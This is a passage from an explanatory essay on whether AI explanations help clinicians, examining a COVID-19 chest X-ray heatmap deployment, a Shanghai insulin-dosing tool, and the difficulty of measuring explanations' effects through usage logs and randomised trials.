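Observing clinicians at work avoids some of these problems. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes how emergency physicians at two hospitals in Southern California responded to an AI tool during the first wave of the pandemic. The tool coloured each point of a chest X-ray by the probability of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid instead of air). Physicians saw the coloured copy beside the ordinary X-ray, about four minutes after the image was ready on average.

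The developers had trained the network on X-rays collected before the pandemic. In earlier tests it had a sensitivity of 82.8% and a specificity of 72.6%, so it wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the X-rays without pneumonia.

For a month, research assistants contacted physicians remotely while they were treating patients and asked them three questions. Forty-five physicians (24 attending physicians and 21 residents) answered about 202 X-rays. Most found the tool easy to use. In 41 of the 202 responses (20%), the physician said that it had contributed to a decision. Residents said so more often than attending physicians, in 26% of responses compared with 17%. Physicians could name more than one kind of decision:

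| Decision the heatmap contributed to | Responses |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Diagnostic tests | 11 |
| Length of stay in the department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Whether to admit the patient | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

Ud Din and colleagues instead report that the physicians in this study did not change their diagnoses despite seeing predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps, and they count it among the four studies with no effect on decisions. The original paper doesn't support that account. Carlile and colleagues did not compare diagnoses made before and after physicians saw the heatmap, and in six responses the physician credited it with contributing to the final diagnosis. Some physicians said the heatmap had revealed subtle signs they had missed. Several ordered COVID-19 tests because of it, and some of those tests were positive.

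The tool also did not use Grad-CAM. Its heatmap showed the network's prediction for each point of the X-ray, so the heatmap was itself the AI's advice, and there was no separate diagnosis for it to explain. Even a perfectly controlled version of this study would have measured the effect of advice rather than of an explanation.

The responses show that physicians could fit the tool into a crowded department and usually felt it made no difference, but not whether they were right to ignore it in the 161 cases where it did not contribute. Many of those X-rays may have been easy to read without help. The 41 cases where it did contribute are just as hard to judge, because the researchers did not report whether the heatmap was correct in each one. Given the tool's specificity, false alarms may have led some physicians to order tests or keep patients longer.

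Physicians could also decline to answer, so the sample may over-represent enthusiasts or critics. And people don't always know what has influenced them, as the sepsis experiment suggested.

### What hospitals can learn from records of use

Ud Din and colleagues call the emergency department study the only real-time prospective deployment, but they classify three other studies as taking place in real or nearly real clinical care. In one, 46 clinicians evaluated explanations of fetal ultrasound scans and judged the outlines of anatomical structures useful in 72.4% of cases, though this is again an opinion rather than a measure of performance. In another, clinicians at three centres graded narrowed neck arteries more accurately with an explainable AI, but the review does not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI's grades.

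The insulin tool that He and colleagues tested has been in use at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai since December 2022. Clinicians click a window to see the recommended dose, and can then click "Expand explanation" to see the ten most important reasons. The results on clinicians' decisions come from the test on 40 stored records, not from use on the wards. But software could record how often clinicians open the explanation, because they have to click a button to see it.

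If a log of this kind showed that clinicians opened the explanation for 2% of recommendations, researchers could conclude without a comparison group that reading explanations could not have helped clinicians spot errors in the other 98%. The button might still affect those cases, since some clinicians may trust a tool more simply because an explanation is available.

It would be much harder to tell from the log whether explanations help the clinicians who read them. Suppose clinicians open the explanation for 100 of 1,000 recommendations and change the dose in 40 of those cases, but change the dose in only 90 of the other 900. They would be rejecting advice four times as often after reading an explanation (40% compared with 10%). But clinicians may open explanations mainly when a dose already looks wrong. If so, they might have changed the same 130 doses even if no explanations had been available.

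Comparing results before and after a hospital adds explanations is a little better, but the hospital may also have retrained staff or updated the model in the same period. A more reliable method is to give all clinicians the same advice and randomly choose which recommendations, clinicians or wards get the explanation.

Such a trial would have to be large, because a good tool rarely makes errors. Suppose the tool is wrong about one patient in 20, and an explanation raises the share of errors that clinicians catch from 30% to 40%. To detect that improvement by the usual statistical standards, the hospital would need roughly 350 wrong recommendations with the explanation and 350 without it, even if every case were independent. It would have to collect about 14,000 recommendations to get that many wrong ones, and then find out which ones were wrong.

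Effects on patients' health are even harder to detect, and researchers seldom look for them. Ud Din and colleagues found no measurements of patient outcomes in the imaging studies. Four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions that Strong and colleagues reviewed used clinical outcomes in real care, such as asthma attacks or deaths from sepsis, to measure effectiveness. These four studies evaluated whole tools, so a fall in deaths could have come from the advice, the alerts or the extra attention to patients, whether or not the explanations helped.
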